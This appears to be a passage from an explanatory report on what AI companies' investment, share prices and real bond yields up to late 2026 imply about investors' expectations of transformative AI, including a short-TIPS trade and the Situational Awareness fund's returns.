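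That would not transform the economy by itself, because the AI sector started at only about 3% of output. Without further advances, it would add about 5% to GDP by 2030. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of conference call on AI investment*, Jessica Wachter compares the annual effect to that of the 1990s information technology boom.

Wachter and Wachter allow for further advances by assuming a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

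| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the 5% comes directly from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probabilities to represent maximum uncertainty, so the data are not evidence that the transformative scenario is twice as likely as the moderate one. Even in the singularity scenario, AI raises annual growth by an average of 8.3 percentage points, far less than the 30% growth in Chow and colleagues' definition.

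It is also much less than some AI executives predict. Dario Amodei has described a future data centre as a "country of geniuses", which Wachter and Wachter interpret as 300 million extra workers producing $175,000 each, or $52 trillion a year in total. In their model, reaching that level would take about one more jump than the singularity scenario has. The companies' managers could choose to spend these enormous sums without sharing Amodei's expectations.

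The estimate of 2.7 is fairly sensitive to investment in 2027. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies will invest $1.09 trillion that year, but none of them had issued formal guidance for it. If spending in 2027 only matched the forecast for 2026, the implied rise in productivity would be 2.4 times. Managers could also be wrong, as they were about demand for fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s. Or each company might be building as if it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company separately, they get a rise of 2.0 times for Amazon and 6.1 times for Oracle.

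Market power could bias the result in the other direction, because a company that wants to keep prices high will build less than its productivity justifies. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* calls AI companies' spending a good measure of their beliefs, but lists market power and the probability of further booms among the assumptions behind the estimates.

Computer chips also wear out or become obsolete quickly, so a company that expects its chips to pay for themselves within four years can buy them without predicting what will happen by 2040. Buildings and power supplies last longer, but much of the spending still reflects the profits companies expect in the next few years.

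### What the price of the whole market implies

Wachter and Wachter infer growth after 2030 from the price of the S&P 500. They add an assumed equity premium of 5% to the 2.7% real yield on thirty-year TIPS, which gives a real discount rate of about 8%. Under the formula P = D/(r − g), expected dividend growth (g) is the discount rate (r) minus the dividend yield (D/P), or about 7% a year after inflation. If this growth comes from further jumps in AI productivity, the chance of a jump must be about 4% each year.

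The range of outcomes is wide. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 5% and 58%. In the singularity scenario, the average is 231%, and those percentiles are 58% and 440%.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the 4% annual chance as known. With an equity premium of 3% instead of 5%, the price of the S&P 500 would imply dividend growth of 4.6%. Companies also buy back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total payouts. If they spent 1.5% of their market value on buybacks each year, the implied growth in total payouts would fall to 3.1%. That is not far above ordinary economic growth, so the stock market's high price can be explained without an AI boom.

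Two parts of the paper are also in tension. To calculate how AI affects interest rates, Wachter and Wachter assume that people are as willing to shift consumption over time as when γ is 1 in the table above. The stock market is then worth 49.5 times consumption with or without AI, just as the middle row of that table stays at $25. If this assumption is right, we can't infer how much growth investors expect from the market's price-dividend ratio. Elsewhere in the paper, Wachter and Wachter do infer growth from this ratio, but only because they take the discount rate as given there.

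In the same calculation, AI raises the equity premium by about 3 percentage points and the safe interest rate by about half a point, assuming AI has become the whole economy. If AI is 39% of output, as in the singularity scenario, the equity premium rises by only 0.6 points.

### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. Nvidia lost 27% during the month, and its market value was more than $2 trillion below its October peak, according to Boursorama. By 30 November, the Nasdaq was heading for its worst November since 2008.

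Shares fell throughout the industry. On the Monday before Nvidia's quarterly results, chipmakers' shares dropped 5.3%, and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell by between 2.4% and 4.1% (Financial Express, *Wall Street reels from AI selloff as Nvidia earnings, Anthropic IPO loom*, 2026). CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, fell 6.1%. The Nasdaq closed more than 10% below the record it set on 6 October. An index of chipmakers' shares had been up 107% for the year in mid-June but was now up about 43%.

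Boursorama reported several causes. Investors doubted that spending on data centres would earn a good return, and they feared that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates, which would make further building more expensive. Many data-centre companies depend on borrowing, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections of 3 November raised the prospect of more restrictions on new data centres. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, also resigned as chief executive after reports about his private life. The company soon reinstated him, and its shares had their best week in more than three years.

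Anthropic listed in the middle of this. Less than a week later, its shares traded below their offer price of $83, before recovering.

None of these causes is a change in anyone's AI timelines. Huang's resignation was unrelated to AI's capabilities. Doubts about the return on data centres come closest, but a company can lose money on data centres even if AI advances quickly, for example because competition drives down the price of using AI.

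Rising interest rates could have contributed a lot to the fall in share prices. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.60% on 30 October to 2.79% on 27 November, according to 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), a Chinese financial news article. For shares priced at 94 times dividends, a permanent rise of 0.19 percentage points in the discount rate would lower prices by 15% if expected dividends stayed the same. Shares that depend on profits far in the future are so sensitive to interest rates that a large fall in their prices needn't mean investors have become less optimistic about AI.

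Something similar had happened a year earlier, in November 2025. Nvidia's shares were down 11% for the month when Mint reported on fears of an AI bubble, even though the company had just published better results than investors expected. Prices then rose for much of the following year. If these movements reflected changes in AI timelines, investors would have had to revise their views drastically in both directions within about twelve months.

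### Transformative AI or a very profitable product

Nvidia shows how much money a company can make from AI before AI transforms the economy. For the quarter it reported in November 2026, analysts expected revenue of $109 billion and a 90% rise in earnings over the previous year, according to Financial Express. These sales depend on how long other companies keep building data centres, and Nvidia would keep the money even if those companies later regretted their purchases.

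Railways show that a technology can attract enormous investment and change an economy without causing explosive growth. Wachter and Wachter note that the US network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and that GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. That is only about 1.7% a year. About 63% of the network's peak mileage was eventually abandoned, mostly because of competition from cars and roads.

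Expectations for the wider stock market have also been high, but not high enough to imply transformative AI. In September 2025, analysts expected the earnings of S&P 500 companies to grow by 15% a year for five years, which would double them. They expected growth of 10% in Europe, and the World Economic Forum (2025) thought that such forecasts explained much of the gap between US and European share prices.

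Anthropic is a harder case because its value depends more on the distant future. If investors want a return of 8% a year after inflation and expect ordinary growth of 3%, a value of $2 trillion requires the company to pay its shareholders about $100 billion a year, starting soon. If it pays nothing for ten years, it would then have to pay about $216 billion a year. These are huge sums for one company, but $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP. Anthropic could earn that much by selling software that many businesses find useful, even if the economy grows no faster than it does now.

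The same $2 trillion would be a fair price for an investor who sees a 5% chance that transformative AI will make Anthropic worth $40 trillion in today's money, and expects the shares to be worthless otherwise. If that investor's estimate fell to 4%, the shares would be worth a fifth less. They would fall by the same amount if investors who expected only a successful software company cut their profit forecasts by a fifth.

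## Whether AI explains the rise in real yields up to late 2026

Real yields have risen substantially since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that they were too low for a world that expected transformative AI. In November 2026, ten-year TIPS sold at their highest real yield at auction since 2002. Yields should rise if investors come to expect transformative AI soon, so the increase could mean that they have. But yields also rise when governments borrow heavily, central banks fight inflation, and companies build data centres for ordinary profit, and all three were happening in 2026.

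### How far real yields have risen

| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 (average) | 1.29% | 1.42% |
| December 2025 | about 1.9% | 2.58% |
| 19 November 2026 | 2.88% | 3.24% |
| 23 November 2026 | 2.78% | 3.19% |

The January 2023 averages come from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025) and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), both from FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The yields for 19 November 2026 are from the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026), and those for 23 November are from *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German article on Treasury bonds. The ten-year figure for December 2025 is an estimate. According to *US-Anleihen*, the yield rose by about one percentage point in the year to 23 November 2026, which puts it at about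 1.8% in November 2025. It then rose by 0.14 points in December, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

From January 2023 to 19 November 2026, the ten-year real yield rose by about 1.6 percentage points and the thirty-year by 1.8. The thirty-year yield had risen by just as much between December 2021, when it was −0.42%, and January 2023. It had already averaged 1.71% in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

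Real yields in late 2026 were high but not unprecedented. On 19 November, the Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.903%, up from 2.438% in July and 2.653% in September. The last sale at a higher yield was in July 2002, at 3.099% (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). The record ten-year real yield is 4.41%, from January 2000. Thirty-year TIPS have a shorter history because the Treasury stopped selling them for several years, until February 2010. By July 2026, their yield was already the highest since then (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*).

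The next table compares the two maturities to show which years the rise affects. It splits the rise into the change in the yield for the first ten years and the change in the forward yield for the following twenty. The figures are approximate because TIPS pay coupons.

| Period | Change for the first 10 years | Change for the following 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to December 2025 | +0.6 points | +1.4 points |
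| December 2025 to November 2026 | +1.0 points | +0.5 points |

Until the end of 2025, investors mainly wanted a higher return for lending in the distant future, but in 2026 the increase was mainly for lending over the next few years. The five-year real yield rose almost 1.2 percentage points, from 1.47% on 31 December 2025 to 2.64% on 19 November 2026, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 5-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). A single cause would not easily produce both patterns, so there were probably at least two.

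### Expected gains in productivity

In August 2026, Jacob Manoukian, head of US investment strategy at JPMorgan Private Bank, suggested that long-term yields might be rising because investors expect AI investment to produce a productivity boom. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that he called this the more positive interpretation and thought it was getting less attention than inflation and government debt.

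Mike Dolan, a columnist for Reuters, had made a fuller case in May. He argued that AI makes companies want to invest more relative to what people save, and that it should also make the economy grow faster. Both effects raise the neutral, or natural, real interest rate. Dolan cited the Institute of International Finance, which expected a successful AI boom to raise this rate, and Barclays, which had reached a similar conclusion in its annual study of shares and bonds.

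The Ramsey rule gives a rough idea of how much extra growth investors would have to expect to explain the whole rise. With γ at 1, an extra 1.8 points on the thirty-year yield would mean they expect growth to be 1.8 points faster for thirty years, nearly doubling the usual 2%. With γ at 0.53, the average coefficient from Chow and colleagues' regressions on changes, they would have to expect 3.4 points of extra growth. Both forecasts would be extraordinary, though far below 30% growth. Productivity seems more likely to explain only part of the rise.

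The timing also fits this explanation poorly. The thirty-year real yield hardly changed between October 2023, when it averaged 2.48%, and December 2025, when it averaged 2.58%, although OpenAI released both o1 and GPT-5 in that time. Investors may have become more hopeful about AI while something else held yields down, but there is no sign of this in the yields. A productivity boom should be well under way by the late 2030s, yet the forward yield for that period onwards rose by only about half a percentage point in 2026, when AI was constantly in the news.

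Productivity statistics don't provide much evidence for the AI explanation either. Hindustan Times' *Governments are making a dangerous bet on the AI boom* notes that AI had not yet raised productivity measurably, even in China, where its use was arguably the most widespread. This is consistent with an explanation based on expectations, but investors would then be relying on forecasts.

Dolan himself pointed to a further difficulty in the work of Dario Perkins, an economist at TS Lombard, who found that estimates of the neutral rate tend to move with the share of GDP that goes to wages. That share was still falling in 2026. Perkins expected it to recover, but wrote that if it didn't, the talk of permanently higher bond yields was probably wrong. His reasoning resembles that of the models in which unequal gains lower interest rates.

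### Borrowing by the hyperscalers

Hyperscalers, the companies that build the most data centres, used to pay for them mostly with their profits. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Vivek Paul of the BlackRock Investment Institute described the result as a competition for capital with few recent precedents.

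This borrowing makes sense even if borrowers expect only ordinary profits, so it is weak evidence of short timelines. It explains higher yields better in 2026 than in earlier years, because the big increase in issuance came after most of the rise in the thirty-year yield. Heavy borrowing for a building boom should also affect yields mainly while the boom lasts, and so affect shorter maturities most. Yields on shorter maturities did rise most in 2026.

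It is harder to say how much the borrowing could have raised yields. At the pace of the first seven and a half months, hyperscalers would issue about $350 billion of bonds in 2026. The US government was on course for a deficit of $1.9 trillion, more than five times as much. Manoukian thought AI-related issuance might reach half of the Treasury's coupon bond issuance by the end of the year, but this comparison presumably leaves out much of the government's borrowing.

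Brooks (2026) makes a related objection in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*. If the hyperscalers were using up the world's savings, companies as a group should be spending far more than they save. He finds that this gap was nowhere near as large as in the technology bubble of the early 2000s, whereas government borrowing was large by historical standards. It makes sense to measure companies as a group because much of what one company spends on AI becomes another's profit. When Microsoft borrows to buy chips, Nvidia keeps part of the money, and whatever it saves can be lent again.

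If heavy corporate bond issuance were the main cause of the rise in yields, corporate yields should have risen more than Treasury yields. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the yield on top-rated corporate bonds rose by 0.72 points, from 5.31% to 6.03%, according to FRED's *Reference Tables Interest Rates*. The ordinary ten-year Treasury yield rose by 0.85 points, from 4.14% to 4.99%. The comparison isn't exact, because the corporate index consists of very long bonds, and long yields generally rose less than ten-year yields in 2026. Still, it doesn't support the idea that corporate borrowing was the larger pressure on yields. It also counts against Kung and colleagues' theory that good news about AI should make Treasury bonds safer relative to corporate ones.

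If borrowing pushed yields up, they should eventually fall again. Robertson quotes Matt King, founder of the research firm Satori Insights, who expected real yields to keep rising until they stopped the borrowing that was driving them. If investors instead demanded higher yields because they expected transformative AI, an end to the hyperscalers' building would not by itself give them a reason to accept lower ones.

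### Government deficits and the term premium

Brooks thinks deficits are the main cause of the rise in yields. In his view, investors now demand extra compensation for holding long-term government bonds because public debt is growing out of control. In 2026, the US deficit was about 6% of GDP, France's was 5% and Britain's 4%, and investors had little reason to expect any of these governments to reduce its deficit soon.

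Central banks had also stopped holding yields down by buying government debt. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve bought so many TIPS that it dominated the market, and the thirty-year real yield fell to about −0.6% at the end of 2021, by Richter's figures. The yield began to climb once the Fed reduced its purchases, though the Fed still owned 17.6% of all TIPS in July 2026. This reversal probably had most of its effect before January 2023, but private investors have had to absorb new government debt without the Fed's help ever since.

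Both influences should work through the term premium, and the pattern from 2023 to 2025 is consistent with a higher one. The thirty-year yield rose about twice as much as the ten-year yield, so investors were demanding higher yields mainly for lending over the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s. Investors who thought AI would transform the economy in the 2040s might have demanded the same, but traders in those years often worried about debt and rarely discussed AI in the 2040s.

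One version of the deficit explanation doesn't fit the data. The Hindustan Times article mentions the fear that governments will eventually force central banks to inflate away government debt. That fear should raise breakeven inflation, but the thirty-year breakeven rate was only 2.16% on 19 November 2026. If deficits pushed up real yields, they did so because investors had to be persuaded to hold more bonds, or because investors expected governments to compete with companies for savings.

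Yields also rose in other countries, which rules out explanations that apply only to the United States. In May, thirty-year British yields were the highest since 1998 and thirty-year Japanese yields were the highest on record (Towfighi, 2026, *30-year US Treasury yield hits highest level in 19 years*). These are nominal yields, so inflation may explain some of the rise. But Robertson found that by August, British and German ten-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade.

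Unfortunately, the remaining explanations all predict a rise in many countries at once. Many governments were borrowing heavily. Savings cross borders, so spending on American data centres can raise interest rates in Europe. And transformative AI would affect people in every country, especially if it caused extinction. Al Cattermole, a bond manager at Mirabaud Asset Management, told Robertson that spending on defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe than AI. If he is right, European yields would have risen even without an AI boom, so AI is less likely to explain most of the rise in America.

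### Inflation and the Federal Reserve

News reports in 2026 usually attributed the rise in yields to inflation. The war with Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised oil prices. In May, when thirty-year Treasury bonds yielded 5.2%, investors told Towfighi that they were worried about persistent inflation. In September, CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* gave a similar explanation and added that inflation might force the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

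Fear of inflation by itself raises the yield on ordinary bonds but not on TIPS. The table compares the two yields at ten years, using real yields for May and September from ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

| Date | Ordinary yield | Real yield | Breakeven inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 4.48% | 2.04% | 2.44% |
| September 2026 | 4.99% | 2.64% | 2.35% |
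| 19 November 2026 | 5.04% | 2.88% | 2.16% |

From May to November, ordinary yields rose by 0.56 percentage points and real yields by 0.84, while breakeven inflation fell. In *Is It Real?*, a blog post from September, the economist Chinn (2026) noted that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February was in real yields. Richter blamed fears of inflation for the high thirty-year yield in July, but by his own figures investors expected inflation of only about 2.15% a year.

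Inflation could still have raised real yields through the Federal Reserve. If investors trust the Fed to bring inflation down, they will expect it to keep interest rates well above inflation for a while, so real yields rise and breakeven inflation stays low. This happened in 2026. The Fed had cut its main rate to about 3.6% by the beginning of the year and raised it to about 3.9% by November. Two-year Treasuries yielded 4.76% on 19 November, so investors probably expected several more increases. According to *US-Anleihen*, investors saw a 95% chance of another increase in December.

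A tougher Fed explains the pattern of the 2026 rise better than anything else. Real yields rose by about 1.2 percentage points for the first five years, 0.8 for the next five and 0.5 for the twenty after that. Fed policy doesn't explain the last of these increases well, because a central bank fighting an oil shock in 2026 has no obvious reason to keep real rates high in 2045. AI may also be part of the reason the Fed had to act. Dolan argued in May that central banks were letting real policy rates fall below zero during an investment boom and risked having to catch up.

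Part of the rise may reflect forced selling of inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) rather than a change in expectations. On 19 November, ten-year breakeven inflation, the average inflation rate at which TIPS and ordinary Treasury bonds return the same, was only 2.15%, although consumer prices had risen by 3.8% in the year to October by the Fed's preferred measure. David Enna, who writes about TIPS auctions, considered 2.15% highly unlikely as a forecast and thought it reflected that week's market turmoil. TIPS make up less than 7% of Treasury debt and are harder to sell quickly than ordinary bonds. If investors who needed cash were selling them cheaply, real yields overstated the real return lenders wanted. With breakeven inflation at its May level, the ten-year real yield that day would have been 2.6% instead of 2.88%. But the pressure on ordinary yields persisted, and they were back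 at about 5.06% on 2 December, according to *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026).

### What bonds did when AI shares fell

Brooks saw the sell-off in AI shares in early November as a natural experiment. Investors had begun to worry that the midterm elections would lead to tighter rules on data centres. He reasoned that if AI had been pushing up long-term yields, they should now fall.

On 6 November, the government announced that employers had added 165,000 jobs, when economists had expected 70,000. Good news about jobs usually raises yields, but Brooks thought investors would react less than usual if they believed growth depended on AI and AI was in trouble. The two-year yield rose by five basis points, at least as much as usual. Brooks also found that the two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, while the forward yield for the ten years starting a decade from now did not. He concluded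 that deficits, not AI, had pushed up long yields.

Real yields give him some support. The seven-year real yield rose from 2.42% on 30 October to 2.51% on 4 November and was 2.46% the next day, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 7-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The ten-year real yield also rose over November as a whole, but that rise was probably one reason AI shares fell, so the month isn't a clean test of how AI affects bonds.

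Brooks's conclusion about the hyperscalers goes further than his evidence. Suppose their building boom was going to last until 2032. It would have raised yields for the years until 2032, and an early end would lower those yields. Either way, it would have little effect on the forward yield for 2036 to 2046. A fall in two-year and ten-year yields but not in the forward yield is therefore roughly what we should expect if AI borrowing had been pushing up the shorter yields. The test does suggest that something else was keeping the forward yield high.

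Deficits are a good candidate explanation, but Brooks settled on them by ruling out others, and the election may have changed investors' expectations about taxes and spending in the same week. His test also has little to do with transformative AI. An investor who expected transformative AI in 2040 had no strong reason to change that forecast because of the sell-off, so the forward yield could contain a large premium for transformative AI and still not move.

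Bonds had reacted differently three weeks earlier, on 15 October. The ten-year yield fell by nine basis points to 5.10% and the thirty-year yield by ten to 5.43%, even though two reports that day showed higher inflation than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, links the fall in yields to doubts about whether the AI boom could last. CoreWeave's bonds had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar that week, and the research firm Gartner had estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 to earn a healthy return but would probably get $3.6 trillion. Yardeni thought that investors were lowering their growth forecasts and that strong growth had caused much of the earlier rise in yields.

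Because the thirty-year yield fell as much as the ten-year yield, the forward yield for the late 2030s onwards must have fallen by about ten basis points too. Brooks looked for this reaction in November and didn't find it. However, when a company's bonds collapse, investors often move their money into safer Treasury bonds, which lowers yields even if nobody has changed their mind about growth. The fall also didn't last, and by 13 November the ten-year yield was at 5.15%.

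Neither episode is strong evidence. Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 model releases to find an effect of about ten basis points and still could not be sure of it, whereas Brooks relies on one week and Yardeni on one day. The two episodes also point in opposite directions. The safest conclusion is that investors sometimes treat bad news for AI companies as a reason to buy bonds, and that other influences are easily large enough to hide this effect.

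### The probability the rise would imply

Suppose we ignore all the other explanations and attribute the whole rise since January 2023 to transformative AI. A probability p that money becomes worthless within T years adds −ln(1 − p)/T to the yield, as the case for low rates showed. If the yield has risen by an amount x, we can turn this around:

p = 1 − e^(−xT)

For the thirty-year yield, x is 1.82 percentage points, so xT is 0.546 and p is 42%. For the ten-year yield, x is 1.59 points and p is 15%. The table also shows the results if transformative AI explains only part of the rise.

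| Share of the rise due to transformative AI | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15% | 42% |
| Half | 8% | 24% |
| A quarter | 4% | 13% |

The top row is an upper bound under this model. It assumes that investors saw no chance of transformative AI in January 2023 and that nothing else has raised yields since. The second assumption is certainly false, because the Fed, government borrowing and ordinary investment in data centres must account for some of the rise, and probably most of it. The calculation is also very sensitive to its starting date. If we start in December 2021, when the thirty-year yield was −0.42%, the same method gives a 67% chance of transformative AI within thirty years, although half of the rise since then happened before most investors had tried a chatbot.

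Even as an upper bound, the 42% is uncertain, because other forces may have been pulling yields down. Some of these could come from AI itself, such as saving by workers who fear for their jobs. If yields would otherwise have fallen by half a point, AI would have to explain a rise of 2.3 points in the thirty-year yield, and the implied chance would be 50%. The 42% also assumes that money becomes completely worthless. If money kept a quarter of its value on average, because some of the outcomes were booms in which people still wanted to buy things, the implied chance would be 56%. If investors had already seen a 10% chance within thirty years in January 2023, they would now see 48%.

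So we can't learn much from the thirty-year yield about whether investors give transformative AI a small or large chance by the 2050s. The ten-year yield is more informative. A 50% chance of money becoming worthless within ten years, roughly the least that short timelines imply, should add 6.9 percentage points to the yield. Added to the January 2023 level, that would have made the ten-year real yield 8.2%, but it was 2.88%. If investors had priced in an even chance of transformative AI by 2036, other forces would have had to lower the yield by more than five points in under four years, when nearly everything bond investors were worried about should have raised it.

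## What the trades have returned since 2023

Thirty-year real yields roughly doubled between the end of 2022 and November 2026. Anyone who shorted long-term TIPS over that period, a bet Chow and colleagues had suggested, could have made a profit while money was still useful. That counts against the claim that believers in short timelines had no worthwhile trade, but the bet earned much less than buying shares.

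### Shorting a thirty-year inflation-linked bond

Suppose you shorted $100 of a new thirty-year TIPS at the end of 2022, with a coupon equal to its real yield of 1.6%. You bought it back on 23 November 2026, when thirty-year TIPS yielded 3.19% and your bond had about 26.1 years left. Before inflation, the bond's price is

price = (c/y) × [1 − (1 + y/2)^(−2T)] + 100 × (1 + y/2)^(−2T)

where c is the annual coupon in dollars, y is the new yield and T is the number of years left. The first part is the value of the remaining coupons, here $28.20, and the second is the value of the final payment, $43.78. The price is therefore $71.98, a fall of 28%.

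You also owe the lender for inflation. Consumer prices rose roughly 12.5% over the period, so buying the bond back costs 1.125 × $71.98, or about $81. The coupons, which also grow with inflation, come to about $6.60.

Meanwhile, the $100 from the sale earns interest. Three-month Treasury bills paid over 5% for much of 2023 and 2024, and 3.69% in April 2026, according to Trading Economics' *United States 30 Year TIPS Yield* (2026). At an average of 4.5% a year, you earn about $18.10, allowing for the coupons you pay along the way.

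| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sell the borrowed bond | +$100.00 |
| Earn interest on the proceeds | +$18.10 |
| Pay the coupons | −$6.60 |
| Buy the bond back, including inflation | −$81.00 |
| Profit | +$30.50 |

If yields had stayed at 1.6%, you would have roughly broken even, because the interest would have covered almost all of the coupons and inflation. The profit came from the rise in yields. A borrowing fee of 0.5% a year would have reduced that profit by about $2.

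The result is also approximate because the calculation uses the thirty-year yield for a bond with 26 years left, and because official yields come from quoted prices, not actual transactions, as the US Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026) explains.

Auction results for a newer bond show how much inflation can cost a short seller. In February 2026, the Treasury sold a thirty-year TIPS with a coupon of 2.375% at a real yield of 2.473%, which implies a price of about $97.90. When it sold more of the bond on 20 August, the price before inflation was $88.32, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). But the inflation adjustment had reached 3.055%, so buyers paid $91.02. A short seller would therefore have lost more than a quarter of the gain from the lower price to the bond's lender.

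### The largest losses along the way

The trade from the end of 2022 began badly. The thirty-year real yield averaged only 1.42% in January 2023, which put the bond's price at about $104.

Yields then rose to 2.56% by October 2023, the highest level up to July 2024 according to GuruFocus' *30-year Treasury Inflation-Indexed Security, Constant Maturity* (2024). This put the position about $20 in profit. By the end of the year, the yield had dropped to about 1.9% and the profit to about $7.

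That drop was much worse for anyone who had just started. A trader with $100 who shorted $300 of new thirty-year TIPS at the October peak would have lost about $45 by the end of the year. The remaining $55 would have been 16% of the position's value, too little for a broker who required 25%.

Yields fell to 2.43% on 27 February 2026, still below their October 2023 peak, according to Convex Trade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). A trader who had started at the peak would have gained nothing from higher yields for more than two years. The rise to 3.19% came in the following nine months.

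### How shares compared

Short sellers need collateral, so the fairest comparison uses an investor who kept $100 in Treasury bills and shorted $100 of bonds. By the end of 2025, this investor had about $137. The table compares that with $100 invested in shares at the end of 2022, excluding dividends.

| Investment | Approximate value at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Treasury bills plus the bond short | $137 |
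| S&P 500 | $178 |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | $280 |
| Nvidia | $1,280 |

By 23 November 2026, the first investor had about $149. In mid-November, chipmakers' shares were still up about 43% for the year, so the semiconductor investment was worth about $400, down from about $580 in mid-June.

Shares also had much larger falls. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost 17% in a day after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, which made investors question how many chips AI would need. The semiconductor index lost 12.25% on 5 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026), a repost from the finance blog ZeroHedge. Nvidia fell 27% that month. Even if that fall had started from its level at the end of 2025, the original investor would still have had more than nine times their money.

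A patient investor could therefore have ignored these falls, unless they had borrowed heavily. Ten-year real yields rose during November 2026, so a bond short would probably have offset some of the losses on AI shares that month.

### A fund built on short timelines

The best-known investor to act on short timelines is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024, as he was launching an investment firm called Situational Awareness, he published a series of essays of the same name, in which he predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said AI was an industrial process that would soon require giant computing clusters, power plants and chip factories. His early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

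This thesis led him to companies that supply what AI needs, including memory chip makers and firms that rent out computing power. The thesis does not depend on how savers respond to the prospect of wealth or extinction.

Large US investment managers must report some of their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. The table shows the totals from the fund's filings. The totals up to March 2026 come from Arkolith (2026), a website that compiles such filings. The June total comes from Freedom Bunker, and the September total comes from Singh (2026), *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*.

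| Date of holdings | Reported value |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | $0.25 billion |
| 30 June 2025 | $2.1 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | $5.5 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | $13.7 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $20.2 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.6 billion |

These totals are a poor measure of how much the fund had bet on AI. According to Arkolith's *Situational Awareness Partners LP* (2026), $8.5 billion of the March total was in put options, which gain value when a share price falls. Only $3.9 billion was in shares, and $1.4 billion was in call options, which gain value when a share price rises. Filings also value options by the shares they cover, which can be worth many times what the fund paid for the options. The newsletter *Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker* interpreted the March filing as a continued bet on AI infrastructure, with much more protection against a fall in chipmakers'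 shares.

Form 13F also leaves out short positions, loans, private companies and most shares listed abroad, so the fund's filings omitted its stakes in Anthropic (before its listing), the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix and Japan's Kioxia. The information is also old by the time it appears, because managers have 45 days after a quarter ends to file, as the blogger kiankyars (2026) notes in *situational awareness lp*.

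### What the fund earned and lost

The filings don't give returns, so these figures come from press reports, mostly of what the fund told its investors. The German article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026) reports a gain of 193% after fees in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026. The fund then lost 65% in the third quarter, leaving it up 88.5% for the first nine months of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*.

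If these figures are right, $100 invested at the start of 2025 grew to about $1,580 by the end of June 2026 and then shrank to about $550 by the end of September. That is still a very large return, but someone who invested $100 at the end of June had about $35 left three months later.

Several reports put the fund's peak size at $45 billion, but The Business Times' *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’ stock holdings* (2026) gives about $20 billion. The fund began 2026 with a little over $4 billion of its investors' money, and a gain of 439% would have turned that into about $22 billion. The larger figure probably includes borrowed money, as the German article suggests.

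The July losses came from both sides of the portfolio. Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), another ZeroHedge repost and openly hostile to Aschenbrenner, quotes his November letter to investors. For every $100 of its own money, the fund entered July with $160 of investments it expected to rise and $100 of short positions. If those investments fall by 35% and the shorted assets rise by 10%, such a fund loses $66 of every $100. In fact, SK Hynix and Kioxia fell by 55% to 65%, while some of the software and outsourcing companies the fund had shorted rose by 30% to 50%.

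On 30 July, the hedge fund Citadel bought most of the $16 billion of public holdings in Aschenbrenner's fund at a 10% discount. Over the next five trading days, CoreWeave rose by 47%, Sandisk by 33% and SK Hynix by 19%, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). The sale locked in losses that a fund without loans could have partly waited out. Aschenbrenner wrote that July should have cost the fund a little over half its value instead of two-thirds, according to NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*.

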